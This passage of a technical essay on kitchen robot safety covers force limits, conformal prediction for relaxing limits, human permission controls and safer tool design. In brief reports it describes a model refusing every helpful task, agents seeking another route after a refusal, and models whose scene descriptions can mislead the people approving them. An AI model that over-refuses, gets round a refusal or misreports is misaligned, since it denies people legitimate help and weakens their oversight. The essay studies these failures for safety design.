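Individual models varied widely around these averages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped producing harmful plans but also refused every helpful grip. GPT-4.1 Mini kept all its helpful grips but still produced forceful plans for 27% of the harmful pushing and twisting requests. Newer models may be better at telling harmful requests from helpful ones, although four models from 2026 completed neither of the knife tasks near people in the LEASH tests described earlier.

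Refusing some tasks also doesn't limit the force a model uses in the tasks it accepts. With the added instruction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted fewer helpful requests, but the average size of its planned forces and torques roughly doubled, from 9.4 to 18.5 on the study's scale. Nobody ran the plans on a robot, so the study doesn't show whether even the helpful ones would have been safe. A robot massaging a neck can still press too hard, and a certified force limit would apply whether or not the model recognised the danger.

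Refusals can still add protection, because the model uses information that a force limit doesn't. Massaging and strangling a neck may take similar forces, so the limit could allow both, and only the model could reject the strangling. Letting the model refuse makes sense as an extra restriction under the minimum rule, but nobody should raise the force limit because of its refusals.

### A sponge and a knife

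An outer bound works well for the sponge. If force is capped at 140 N and speed at 0.5 m/s, and people's heads are kept away from the sink, as suggested earlier, the model could choose the stiffness, the target and how hard to push for each pan, and a poor choice would mostly result in a badly scrubbed pan.

No similar cap works for the knife, because the 20 N that chops a carrot also cuts a finger. Reducing the arm's stiffness doesn't help, because at 500 N/m the controller gets the same 20 N by placing the target 4 cm below the point of contact.

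Limits on kinetic energy also fail, because a blade can cut while moving slowly if the motors keep supplying energy. A 4 kg arm sawing at 2 cm/s carries only 0.0008 J, a twenty-fifth of SARA shield's strictest limit for an edge. Limiting the energy the motors supply probably wouldn't protect a finger either. The earlier example needed 0.6 J to push a blade through 3 cm of food, and a finger is thinner, so a limit high enough to cut the food is probably high enough to cut the finger. The outer bound for a knife therefore has to be the boundary around the chopping board described earlier, and something other than the model has to keep hands out of it.

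## Conformal prediction as a test for when to relax

A model that predicts where a cook's hand will be in half a second is often slightly wrong, so a robot moving near the hand needs a safety margin. Conformal prediction uses the model's past errors to set a margin that covers the true position with a chosen probability. It works with any model, even if nobody understands how the model works, so it is an obvious candidate for deciding when a learned judgment is reliable enough to relax a limit.

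### Turning past errors into a margin

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and a separate set of examples with known answers. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the general procedure. For the cook's hand, it would work like this:

1. Record 999 moments in the kitchen that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration set.
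2. For each moment, measure the distance between the predicted and actual positions of the hand. This is the error score.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For 99% coverage, take the score at rank 0.99 × (999 + 1) = 990. This is the quantile. Suppose it is 12 cm.
5. Draw a sphere with a radius of 12 cm around each new prediction. This is the prediction set.

If the new moment is the same kind as the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Of those places, 990 are within the 12 cm, so the sphere contains the hand with a probability of at least 99%. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the spheres are larger.

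In general, the rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where α is the permitted miss rate and n is the number of calibration examples. The rank can't be higher than n, so n must be at least 1/α − 1.

| Coverage | Permitted misses | Minimum calibration examples |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 10 | 9 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 |
| 99.9999% | 1 in a million | 999,999 |

With only 9,998 examples, 99.99% coverage would require the 9,999th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the prediction set would have to be the whole room.

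Using only the minimum of 9,999 examples is also fragile, because the margin then equals the largest error in the set, which a single blurred image could determine. The 99.99% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, note that the coverage from any one set follows a known distribution. With 9,999 examples, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above one in 10,000, and a 5% chance that it is above three in 10,000.

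The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new moment and the calibration moments could have come in any order with equal probability. This condition fails if engineers calibrate in a bright laboratory and the robot then works in a steamy kitchen. Raw video is also a problem because a camera recording 25 images a second collects 9,999 in under seven minutes, and they may all show the same cook at the same sink, which makes them worth far fewer than 9,999 independent examples.

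### A robot that asks when it is unsure

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "none of these". The model gives each option a confidence score, and KnowNo keeps those above a threshold calibrated on 400 examples. The robot carries out the remaining option if there is only one, and asks a person if there are several. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave should ask which bowl if a plastic one and a metal one are on the counter.

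In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo planned correctly in 87% of trials, against a target of 85%, and completed the task in 76%. It asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% when it used a simpler threshold that had the same planning success. Without help, the robot completed 51% of tasks.

The language models in those experiments are long out of date, but the same rule could be used to decide when to relax a limit. The prediction set would contain "clear", "person" or both, and the robot would relax the limit only if the set contained "clear" alone. In an ambiguous scene, the set would contain both labels, so the limit would stay in force.

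KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text description of the scene is correct, so it doesn't cover an object that the camera missed. It also assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly. A target of 85% is reasonable for sorting groceries but would be far too low for deciding whether an arm may speed up.

### How errors collect in the relaxed cases

A coverage guarantee averages over all judgments, but a wrong "clear" judgment matters only when the robot relaxes a limit because of it. Suppose a system makes 10,000 judgments, of which 100 are wrong, and relaxes the limit 1,000 times. If all 100 errors are among the relaxations, 10% of the relaxations are wrong, even though the 99% guarantee still holds.

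Some of this concentration is unavoidable, because when the model misses a person it outputs "clear", which relaxes the limit, while a false alarm keeps the limit in force. If the 100 errors consist of 60 false alarms and 40 missed people, all 40 misses fall among the 1,000 relaxations. That is an error rate of 4%, four times the average.

The remedy that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe is to calibrate only on cases the system would have selected. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) extends such guarantees to other conditions, such as the number of cases selected. With this calibration, a robot that relaxes its limit in 10% of cases would need 9,999 examples of relaxation for a 99.99% guarantee, or about 100,000 recorded moments. The engineers also have to fix the selection rule before calibrating. If they use the new prediction sets to choose again which cases to relax, the guarantee doesn't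 cover that second selection.

Another approach is to calibrate on dangerous cases. Feldman and colleagues had a person watch a robot and stop each run that became unsafe. Their system then raises an alarm whenever the robot's state is close to one from the stopped runs, and conformal prediction sets the distance threshold. This gives a guaranteed miss rate among unsafe cases, which is more useful here than average accuracy.

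The method works with as few as 25 unsafe examples, but the formula above then limits the guarantee to 25 in 26, or about 96%. A guarantee of 99.99% would take 9,999 unsafe examples. Developers could produce these in simulation, but the guarantee would then cover only simulated accidents.

### A camera system with calibrated margins

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to SARA shield, the system described earlier that checks every robot movement against everywhere a person could reach. The original system assumes that body parts could move in any direction at a fixed top speed. The new version predicts where the person will go, so the arm may enter space that the fixed-speed rule would have kept it out of.

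1. Two cameras film the person 25 times a second. A learned model finds 13 joints in each image and estimates how uncertain each position is.
2. Software combines the two views into a 3D pose.
3. A second learned model uses the last 50 poses, or two seconds of movement, to predict the next ten, or 0.4 seconds.
4. Conformal prediction draws a sphere around each predicted joint, calibrated to contain the real joint 99.99% of the time.
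5. SARA shield lets the robot make its next movement only if the robot can't touch the spheres, or the body parts between them, before coming to a stop.

The spheres grow with the model's estimated uncertainty, because the error score is the actual error divided by that estimate. If the calibrated threshold were 5, for example, a clearly visible wrist with an uncertainty of 2 cm would get a 10 cm sphere, and a half-hidden one with an uncertainty of 6 cm would get a 30 cm sphere. This version allows no contact, so it doesn't use SARA shield's energy limits.

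An out-of-distribution monitor checks for images and movements unlike the training data. When it flags an image, the system discards the measured pose and uses the one it had predicted for that moment. The system resumes accepting new motion predictions after three good images in a row. Reusing predictions cut interruptions by 24% and increased the average position error by only 1.9%. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the guarantee for reused predictions.

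The monitor was very good at telling pictures of tigers from pictures of people, but that is much easier than recognising that a cook under a blanket is unusual. In the main safety test, it removed only 2 of 436 failed predictions. That test used recordings similar to the training data, so it is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The table compares the system with a rule based on ISO 13855, under which the person could move at 2 m/s in any direction. Volume means the size of the predicted sets.

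| Method | Median volume | Volume exceeded in 5% of cases | Upper bound on dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed speed of 2 m/s | 0.686 m³ | 3.2 m³ | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Separate margin for each joint and time step | 0.090 m³ | 0.65 m³ | 9.5 in 10 million |
| One strict margin for the whole prediction | 0.413 m³ | 6.4 m³ | 0.19 in 10 million |
| No conformal calibration | 0.011 m³ | 0.17 m³ | 1.6 in 100 |

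The main version, with separate margins, reduces the median volume 7.6-fold, and its failure bound is just inside the range for PL d. Without calibration, the same models could cause a dangerous failure about every 60 hours. The single strict margin has the lowest failure bound, and its median volume is still smaller than the fixed-speed rule's. But its largest sets are about twice as big, so the robot would sometimes stop for a person who is far away.

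### Where the hourly figure comes from

Thumm and colleagues did not run a robot for millions of hours. They split the dangerous failure rate into three factors:

failures per hour = checks per hour × chance that a prediction fails × chance that a failed prediction leads to contact.

SARA shield checks the robot's plan every 4 milliseconds, or 900,000 times an hour. A prediction fails if any joint leaves its sphere at any of the ten time steps. On the test recordings, the upper bound on the failure rate was 1.3%, much higher than one in 10,000 because each prediction contains 130 spheres.

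For the third factor, the team replayed the failed predictions in simulation, with the person at random positions around a moving arm. In four of 265 billion placements, SARA shield wrongly approved a movement that led to contact. Allowing for chance, the upper bound on this rate is about 8 in 100 billion. Multiplying the three factors gives 9.5 in 10 million per hour, with 99.999% confidence.

The confidence level accounts for chance variation within this test, but not for the choice of test. The billions of placements reuse just over 430 failed predictions, all from recordings of one person, and the calibration data are half the recordings of a second person. More placements give a more precise estimate of what happens when these particular predictions fail near the arm, but no information about how a child or an older cook moves. The team also removed movements faster than 2 m/s, because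 the ISO rule assumes they don't occur. Even so, individual joints left their spheres 1.6 times in 10,000, above the target of 1 in 10,000.

The result also depends heavily on how often someone is in the robot's path. In the simulation, a person is always within 10 m of the robot but in its path for only 2.3 minutes an hour. If the failure rate rises in proportion to that time, 2.5 minutes an hour would be too much for PL d. A cook who works in the arm's path for half of every hour would raise the bound 13-fold, to about 12 in a million, in the range for PL a.

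Counting exposure this way is itself questionable. Thumm and colleagues count a failure as dangerous only if the robot touches someone, whereas PFHd also includes failures that happen while nobody is nearby. Exposure already affects which performance level ISO 13849-1 requires, so their method gives the robot credit for rare exposure twice.

They describe their bound as "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d. The standard's requirements for architecture, self-tests and software still apply. Their system has a single channel, so one hardware fault could disable it. On a real arm with a depth camera, the robot stopped before the operator could reach it in every test, but they don't report the number of tests.

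The method assumes that exactly one person is present throughout, which is its most important restriction for a robot that speeds up in an empty room. Thumm and colleagues leave the case of people entering or exiting to future work, and the system treats an image without a person as out of distribution, so it can't certify that nobody is there. It could help an arm keep working while a visible cook stands at the sink, but its guarantee wouldn't cover a child who walks in behind the cook.

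### Certifying only where the model is reliable

*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studies a safety filter that loosens as it learns what a person is likely to do. In the simulated example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing the road. The person could be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 m/s or a Segway rider moving at up to 8 m/s, and could be heading for any of nine places. Once the car's software rates the Segway as unlikely, the filter stops guarding against the higher speed.

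This makes the car far more useful. In 1,000 trials against a person trained to deceive the car, the filter kept 94.3% of trials safe and completed the task in 99.8%. A filter that ignored what the car had learned kept 77.7% safe and completed the task in 37.6%. But if the car wrongly rules out the Segway, the filter relaxes when its protection is most needed.

Hu first certified the filter for all starting situations together. The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 simulated trials, which supports a safety level of 97.34% with 99.999% confidence. The car had misjudged the person in 338 of the failures. Hu then trained a classifier to predict where such misjudgments would occur, and certified the filter only for the remaining situations. Failures fell to 107, and the certified level rose to 99.21%.

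The classifier excluded about 5% of situations, and in those the car would hand over to a driver or use a stricter filter. Without the classifier, Hu had to reject many more situations to certify the same safety level. This method also avoids the selection problem described above, because it tests the relaxed filter on the same kinds of situations the car will use it in.

The certified level is still low for a safety function. If 0.79% of encounters may end in failure, even one encounter an hour allows a failure rate 7,900 times the limit for PL d. Ordinary pedestrians don't try to deceive cars, so the real rate would probably be lower, but the guarantee covers only the simulated opponent and assumes that the filter doesn't change how people behave. It also depends on the classifier. In 101 of the 107 remaining failures, the car had again misjudged the person in a situation that the classifier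 had accepted.

### When the kitchen changes

A home gradually stops resembling the data used for calibration as someone moves a lamp, the family starts wearing winter clothes, or a baby learns to crawl. The robot can cause changes too. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, point out that people react to a robot's plan, so a new plan can invalidate margins calibrated on the old one. For example, a cook may reach across a slow arm but stay clear of a fast one, or get used to the fast one and reach across it too.

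Huang and colleagues simulate how people would react to each plan, recalibrate the margins and plan again, repeating this several times before the robot moves. The resulting guarantee depends on how closely the simulated reactions match those of real people.

Adaptive methods instead correct the margin during use. Gibbs and Candès introduced the best-known one in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). In a common form, the margin q changes after each prediction:

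new q = q + η(e − α),

where e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η sets the size of the correction. With a 1% target and η = 10 cm, a miss widens the margin by 9.9 cm and each success narrows it by 0.1 cm. If errors can't exceed 1 m, the total number of misses stays within 11 of the target, however the data change. Over 10,000 predictions, that means 89 to 111 misses.

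This guarantee covers the long run, not any particular moment, so most of the misses it allows could occur in the first minutes after a stranger walks in. The margin also narrows during quiet periods until misses reach the target rate, so the method needs some misses to work. Relying on misses is acceptable for a weather forecast, but much less so when a miss can put a robot arm where someone's hand is.

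An undetected person is worse still, because the system can register a miss only by comparing its prediction with where the person actually was. If the camera never detects a cook, the software has no error to measure and may even narrow the margin.

More recent methods adapt faster but keep the long-run guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors as the model learns, so the margins adjust sooner. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) proves that an adaptive method can be as steady as ordinary conformal prediction when nothing is changing, if the total number of misses may stray from its target by about the square root of the number of predictions, or 100 in 10,000. A much tighter tolerance forces coverage at individual moments to fluctuate more.

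Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, tested an adaptive method on a four-legged robot walking among people. Their guarantee limits how often the robot comes too close to someone, and it lists the exceptions openly:

share of moments too close ≤ target + start-up allowance + share with an undetected person + share with no certifiable movement.

The third term matters most for relaxing limits, but the method only counts it. The start-up allowance shrinks very slowly, because halving it requires roughly squaring the number of steps. If it reached a certain size after 10,000 steps, it would take about 100 million to halve. At ten steps a second, 10,000 steps take 17 minutes and 100 million take almost four months.

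### How much testing a low failure rate takes

The alternative to all these methods is to run the robot and count dangerous failures. If the true rate is p per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours is (1 − p)^N. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5%, which requires N to be about 3/p. For a rate of one in a million per hour, this gives the earlier figure of three million failure-free hours, and any failure during the test increases the hours required.

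| Dangerous failures during the test | Hours needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3 million |

A thousand home robots working two hours a day would need about four years to collect three million hours. If the maker updates the model during that time, the earlier hours may no longer count.

Conformal prediction also needs a very large amount of data. To support the earlier limit of 1 in 30 million per relaxation, the minimum calibration set is almost 30 million examples, or a million hours of work at 30 relaxations an hour. The guarantee then holds only on average across calibration sets. For 95% confidence in one particular set, it needs 90 million examples, or three million hours, the same as direct testing. Thumm and colleagues needed far less data because they simulated where people stand, so their result depends on that simulation being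 realistic.

The method is much more practical where an outer bound limits the harm from a mistake, as it might for a robot scrubbing with a soft sponge. In the earlier break-even example, if a wrong relaxation costs $5 on average, relaxing is worthwhile when fewer than about 1 in 100 relaxations are wrong. Showing such an error rate with 95% confidence takes 299 correct relaxations in a row, or about ten hours of ordinary work with people coming and going. A developer could repeat the test after every software update, and an installer after a change to the kitchen.

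## Asking a person to unlock a hazardous capability

If nobody can show that a learned model is reliable enough to relax a limit, the robot could ask a person before relaxing it. A parent may know that the children are at school, which no kitchen camera can show. Factories have let people unlock risky robot motions for decades, but they rely on much more than the person's approval.

### What the industrial controls show about a person

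A factory robot in automatic mode runs its program behind closed or active safeguards. An operator who needs to work inside the fence, for example to teach the arm a new position, switches the robot to manual mode, often with a key. DGUV's *Industrial robots* recommends that a safe control system monitor the 250 mm/s speed limit in this mode, and that the arm move more slowly where it could crush or shear someone.

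In manual mode, the arm moves only while the operator lightly holds a three-position enabling switch. It stops if the operator lets go or squeezes hard, because a panicked person may clench their hand instead of opening it. Easing off from the full squeeze must not restart the motion, according to *Operation of enabling switches*. A pair of contacts lets the controller detect when one has welded shut. On one ABB robot, if the motors switch off while the operator is holding the switch, the operator has to release it before the motors can restart, so a taped-down switch can't restart the robot.

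Hold-to-run control allows movement only while someone presses a button. ABB's manual *Robot stopping functions* requires the operator to hold both this button and the enabling switch during manual operation at full speed.

| Control | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Someone with access to the key chose this mode | Whether they are still there |
| Enabling switch | Someone is holding the device and can let go | Whether they are watching the robot |
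| Hold-to-run button on a cable | Someone nearby wants this motion to continue | Whether they can see behind the arm |
| 250 mm/s limit | Nothing about the person | Whether they will react |

The speed limit makes the other controls useful by giving people time to react. An older ISO definition, reproduced by ABB, describes reduced speed as slow enough for people to move away or stop the robot. A startled person might take a second to let go, and in that time an arm moves 25 cm at 250 mm/s but 1.5 m at 1.5 m/s.

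None of these controls checks that the operator has a clear view. Factories rely on training for that, and on the person holding the switch usually being the one in danger. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) assumes that the public is excluded and that all operators are working adults, neither of which can be assumed in a home.

### Three ways to give permission at home

A home robot could use the same controls with small changes. Using a physical key kept on a high shelf is better evidence that an adult made the decision than using a phone, which may be lying unlocked on the sofa. The main design choice is how much one permission covers.

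| Permission | What the robot checks | How long it lasts | What withdraws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock once | Someone has the key or code | Until someone locks it again, perhaps months later | A person remembering to lock it |
| Approve each task | Someone answered a request about this task | Until the task ends or the time runs out | Completion, expiry or a stop |
| Hold throughout | A hand is on the control now | As long as the person holds it | Letting go, clenching or a lost connection |

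Unlocking once is convenient, but the home can change afterwards. A couple who unlocked knife use in June may have a crawling baby by December. Requiring someone to hold a control throughout the task gives much stronger evidence, but they could have done the chopping themselves in the time they spend holding it.

Having a person approve each task avoids both problems if the tasks are long enough. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a study of software agents, people took a median of 33 seconds to decide on a request that set out the evidence. The restaurant robot described earlier saved ten seconds per relaxation, 30 times an hour. At that speed of decision, asking a cook to approve each relaxation would take 16.5 minutes an hour to save five.

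Combining a standing permission with later requests can also make people less careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

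Participants who decided every action blocked about 60% of the unwanted ones, while those who set standing rules blocked about 40%. The "allow" rules caused little of this difference. Participants with standing rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, then approved 67% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan's study doesn't establish why, but people who had set rules may have assumed that the system had already filtered out bad requests. They felt no less in control than the others, so a household's confidence in its robot's permissions is weak evidence that the permissions work.

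A refusal needs a clear scope too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that software agents are designed to look for another route after a user refuses permission. A robot that is refused permission to use a knife could pick up scissors instead. The lock therefore has to cover every blade, and the safety controller has to enforce it even if the model doesn't request permission.

### Repeated requests become a habit

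Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) measured how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones. Paid testers, 1,053 in all, answered permission prompts from a coding agent, and partway through each session one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

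The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a knife in their own kitchen. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. But neither point easily explains the fall within a session. A kitchen robot that asked before every cut would reach 50 prompts while slicing its second carrot.

In ordinary use, people approved 97% of the agent's individual permission prompts but rejected 39% of its plans. Some of that gap probably exists because most individual commands are harmless, while people may reject a plan because they disagree about how to do the work. The gap still suggests that people give more thought to one request about a whole task than to many small ones.

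Asking more often can reduce safety, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose a robot asks only about its riskiest tasks, which include 90% of the dangerous ones, and the owner catches 17% of those dangerous tasks. The owner then catches about 15% of all dangerous tasks. If the robot asks about every task and the owner's catch rate drops to 5%, the owner catches about a third as many.

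Some people stop answering permission requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and in 80 of them users had approved all actions automatically. A robot should not treat a long run of approvals as a reason to widen its permissions, because the owner may have stopped reading the requests.

### The person who approves may not be the person at risk

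A technician who squeezes an enabling switch is protecting their own body, whereas a parent who taps "approve" from the sofa may be exposing a toddler in the kitchen. The parent also has a stake in approving, because they want dinner. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from approving its output, but few homes have an adult available who has no stake in the decision.

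Making permission harder to give than to withdraw would help. Only certain adults could unlock the knife, but anyone could stop the robot, including a guest who has never seen it. A large stop button would suit guests and older children, but it wouldn't help a toddler, who doesn't know the blade is dangerous. Small children therefore need protection that doesn't depend on a person's decision.

### Remote operators

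Current home robots mostly use remote people to finish chores rather than to approve hazardous actions. 1X describes its humanoid NEO as autonomous by default, with remote guidance at times the owner schedules. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported that an operator in a VR headset controls NEO, so the robot may be less autonomous than 1X suggests. Owners can also pilot it from anywhere with an app and a headset.

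AINews reports that owners must consent each time a 1X employee connects to their NEO robot. Owners are agreeing to let that person see into the home and move the robot, not judging whether a particular task is safe at that moment. 1X's product page describes no separate approval for hazardous actions, though NEO has needed one less while 1X has kept it away from hot and sharp objects.

Weave Robotics uses remote help on demand. In its FAQ for the laundry robot Isaac 1, quoted by Reece (2026), the company promises assistance "when needed to guarantee we complete tasks". That promise is sensible for folding towels, but if the task involved a knife, it would give the operator the same reason to approve as the hungry parent, who wants the task finished. For the earlier Isaac 0, New Atlas reports that a remote correction takes 5 to 10 seconds and that Weave collects no audio. An operator connected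 for ten seconds has little time to look for a child and wouldn't hear anyone shout "stop".

Privacy settings can further limit what the operator sees. Road to VR reports that NEO could blur people in the operator's video. Blurring a face does little harm to safety, but blurring a whole person could hide whether their hand is on the carrot.

Delay also adds to the distance the arm travels. If the video and the stop command together take half a second and the operator needs one second to react, an arm at 250 mm/s travels nearly 40 cm before it begins to stop. A remote grip control has the same delay. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes a VR controller that engages the robot when the user squeezes it. The stated purpose of the squeeze is to start without jerking the arm, though it resembles an enabling switch. To work as a safety control, the grip would need a permission that expires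 quickly, like the one suggested for the forklift.

### Approving the model's account

Suppose a parent upstairs gets a phone message from a kitchen robot: "The counter is clear and nobody is nearby. Start chopping?" The message was generated by a learned model from camera images. If the model missed a toddler in the kitchen, the parent can't tell from the phone that the message is wrong. Their approval adds almost no protection against a missed person because it relies on the model's description of the kitchen.

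Even a person who examines the evidence may make the same mistakes as the model. In a kitchen, for example, an open fridge door can block both the camera's view and the parent's. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 that it let through, although they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. Multiplying a model's miss rate by a person's therefore makes the combination look safer than it is.

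Hossain and colleagues tested how much reviewers benefit from better evidence. In one example, an agent asks to send a file to an approved recipient, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the file contains data the user had said not to share. Their system builds the request from a trusted record of what happened and ignores the agent's description. Eighty people each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

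| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| The action, the user's original rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, linked to the likely consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% |

The last improvement could be due to chance. Most of the gain came from showing people more facts, and they still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

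A kitchen request could follow the same principle by leaving out the model's description of the scene.

| Part of the request | Source | What the adult contributes |
|---|---|---|
| "Knife, at the chopping board, for up to 3 minutes" | Settings stored in the safety controller | Whether they want this task done |
| "No knives while children are in the kitchen" | The rule the household wrote | Whether any children are there |
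| "Presence sensor clear. It does not cover the space under the counter." | Rated sensor and installation record | A look under the counter |
| "How many people are in the kitchen?" | The adult, before seeing any count | A count that doesn't depend on the camera |

If the adult's count differs from the camera's, the knife stays locked. Missing information should also keep it locked, as in the strict setting Hossain and colleagues tested. If the tool, area or time changes after approval, the robot has to ask again.

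The adult needs to see the room to answer these questions properly, so the button should be in the kitchen. Even then, the questions can fail if people answer out of habit. Someone who lives alone will soon enter "1" without looking, including on the day a grandchild visits.

### A permission for chopping vegetables

Suppose a household asks a robot to slice three carrots. Cutting a 20 cm carrot into 5 mm slices takes about 40 cuts, so at one cut per second the robot needs about two minutes for all three. A clamp holds the food, and the knife sits in a locked holder beside the board.

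1. An adult loads the carrots and walks to a panel outside the area the presence sensor monitors, with a clear view of the counter.
2. The adult turns a key, looks around and under the counter, answers the request and presses start.
3. The safety controller unlocks the knife for at most three minutes. The adult takes the key away so that a child can't use it.
4. The robot chops, puts the knife back and the holder locks. Another batch needs another request.

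The task can start only from the panel. ISO lists a single point of control among an industrial robot's safety functions, and here it would prevent a phone or a remote operator from starting the knife while the adult is at the counter. The learned model can plan the cuts and stop the robot, but it can't unlock the knife or extend the three minutes.

Four certified checks stay active throughout, whatever the adult or the model has decided:

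| Check | Setting | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The blade stays above the board and holder | Stop |
| Speed | At most 250 mm/s | Stop |
| Presence | Nobody within 1.7 m of the board | Lower the blade onto the board and stop |
| Time | Three minutes | Return the knife if the area is clear; otherwise stop |

The separation formula gives 1.7 m, compared with 1.49 m for the slow arm in the earlier example. Lowering the blade by 5 cm at 250 mm/s takes 0.2 seconds, while braking alone takes 0.1 seconds, and the extra time and movement add about 20 cm. The edge is harder to brush against when it rests on the board, but lowering it there is acceptable only because the sensor triggers before anyone can reach the board. After such a stop, the robot stays still until an adult has checked the kitchen and reset the robot at the panel.

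The presence sensor still stops the knife when a child runs in, even if the adult approved without looking or the model reports an empty room. The adult's approval matters mainly for what the sensor can't detect, such as a child already sitting under the counter. If the installer can't close that gap in detection, the adult should have to hold an enabling switch at the panel and watch until the knife is back in its holder.

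The design is quite inconvenient. Nobody can wash lettuce at the next counter while the robot chops, and in a kitchen too small for anyone to stand 1.7 m from the board, everyone has to leave. Half a minute of checking is also hard to justify for three carrots, though easier to justify for a large pot of soup.

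## Safer tools and kitchens instead of looser limits

The robot in the last example needed a key, a locked knife holder and 1.7 m of empty floor to slice three carrots safely because it used a bare blade. A food processor can slice the same carrots safely while someone washes lettuce beside it.

### Design first, then guards, then warnings

ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, ranks protective measures. Designers first try to remove or reduce a hazard through the design itself. For whatever remains, they add guards (physical barriers) or protective devices such as light curtains. They rely on warnings and instructions last. ISO (2003), an earlier edition, explains the order: built-in measures tend to keep working, whereas safeguards can fail or be defeated, and users may not follow instructions. The EU's Machinery Regulation, as reproduced by Certifico, lists the same steps "in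 the order given".

Letting a learned model permit a robot to hold a bare knife skips the first two steps, because the edge stays exposed and no guard separates it from a hand. ISO 12100 counts equipment that detects people as a protective device, so a developer could argue that the model is one. But the regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, also requires that the failure of any component in such a device stop the moving parts or prevent them from starting. When a model overlooks a cook, the knife keeps moving. Even a perfect detector would only be a safeguard, so the designer would still have to ask first whether the robot needs a bare knife.

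Neither text bans sharp tools. The regulation rules out sharp edges on accessible parts only as far as the machine's purpose allows, and a knife has to be sharp. The designer can still choose where and when the edge is exposed.

### Five substitutes

**Enclosed cutters.** A lid switch keeps the blade from turning until the lid is closed, and stops it if someone opens the lid. Closing the lid must not by itself start the blade. If the blade is 20 cm from the opening, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s reaches it in an eighth of a second. If the blade takes longer than that to stop, the lid needs a lock that holds it shut until the blade has stopped.

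The robot only has to load the carrots, close the lid and press a button, within its ordinary limits. If its model wrongly classifies the lid as closed, the lid switch still keeps the blade from running. IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2025), the current standard for food processors, blenders and slicers, adds requirements for electronic interlocks and clarifies those for remote operation. However, it generally doesn't cover children playing with an appliance, so a robot shouldn't leave a cutter ready to run within a toddler's reach.

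**Induction hobs** heat the pan through a magnetic field and switch off when no suitable pan is absorbing the power. A temperature limit can also keep frying oil well below its ignition point, so the oil stays hot but doesn't catch fire if the robot freezes while cooking. The hob doesn't prevent a child from pulling the pan down.

A robot's knife could have a spring-loaded shroud that covers the blade, and a pin in the chopping station could push the shroud back only while the knife is docked there. Lifting the knife out would let the spring cover the blade again, even in a power cut. The robot's software couldn't expose the blade elsewhere, because no motor would move the shroud. The station would still need something to protect people's hands, such as a fixed guard around the board.

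**Force-limiting mounts.** A spring between the arm and a sponge can limit the pushing force without software, though the same mount doesn't make a knife safe. Suppose the spring starts to give way at 80 N and adds 0.5 N for each millimetre of travel, and a switch stops the arm as soon as the spring yields. If the arm presses in at 0.25 m/s, reacts in 50 milliseconds and brakes at 5 m/s², it travels 19 mm before stopping. The force then peaks at about 89 N, below the 140 N limit for a trapped hand but above the limit for a face. At 0.5 m/s, the spring would need 50 mm of travel.

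Commercial frying robots, such as Miso Robotics' Flippy, move baskets in and out of hot oil in fast-food kitchens. In a fully separated cell, staff put frozen food into a hopper and collect the cooked food from a chute. Interlocked doors keep them away from the arm and the oil, so the arm can move at full speed without having to recognise people.

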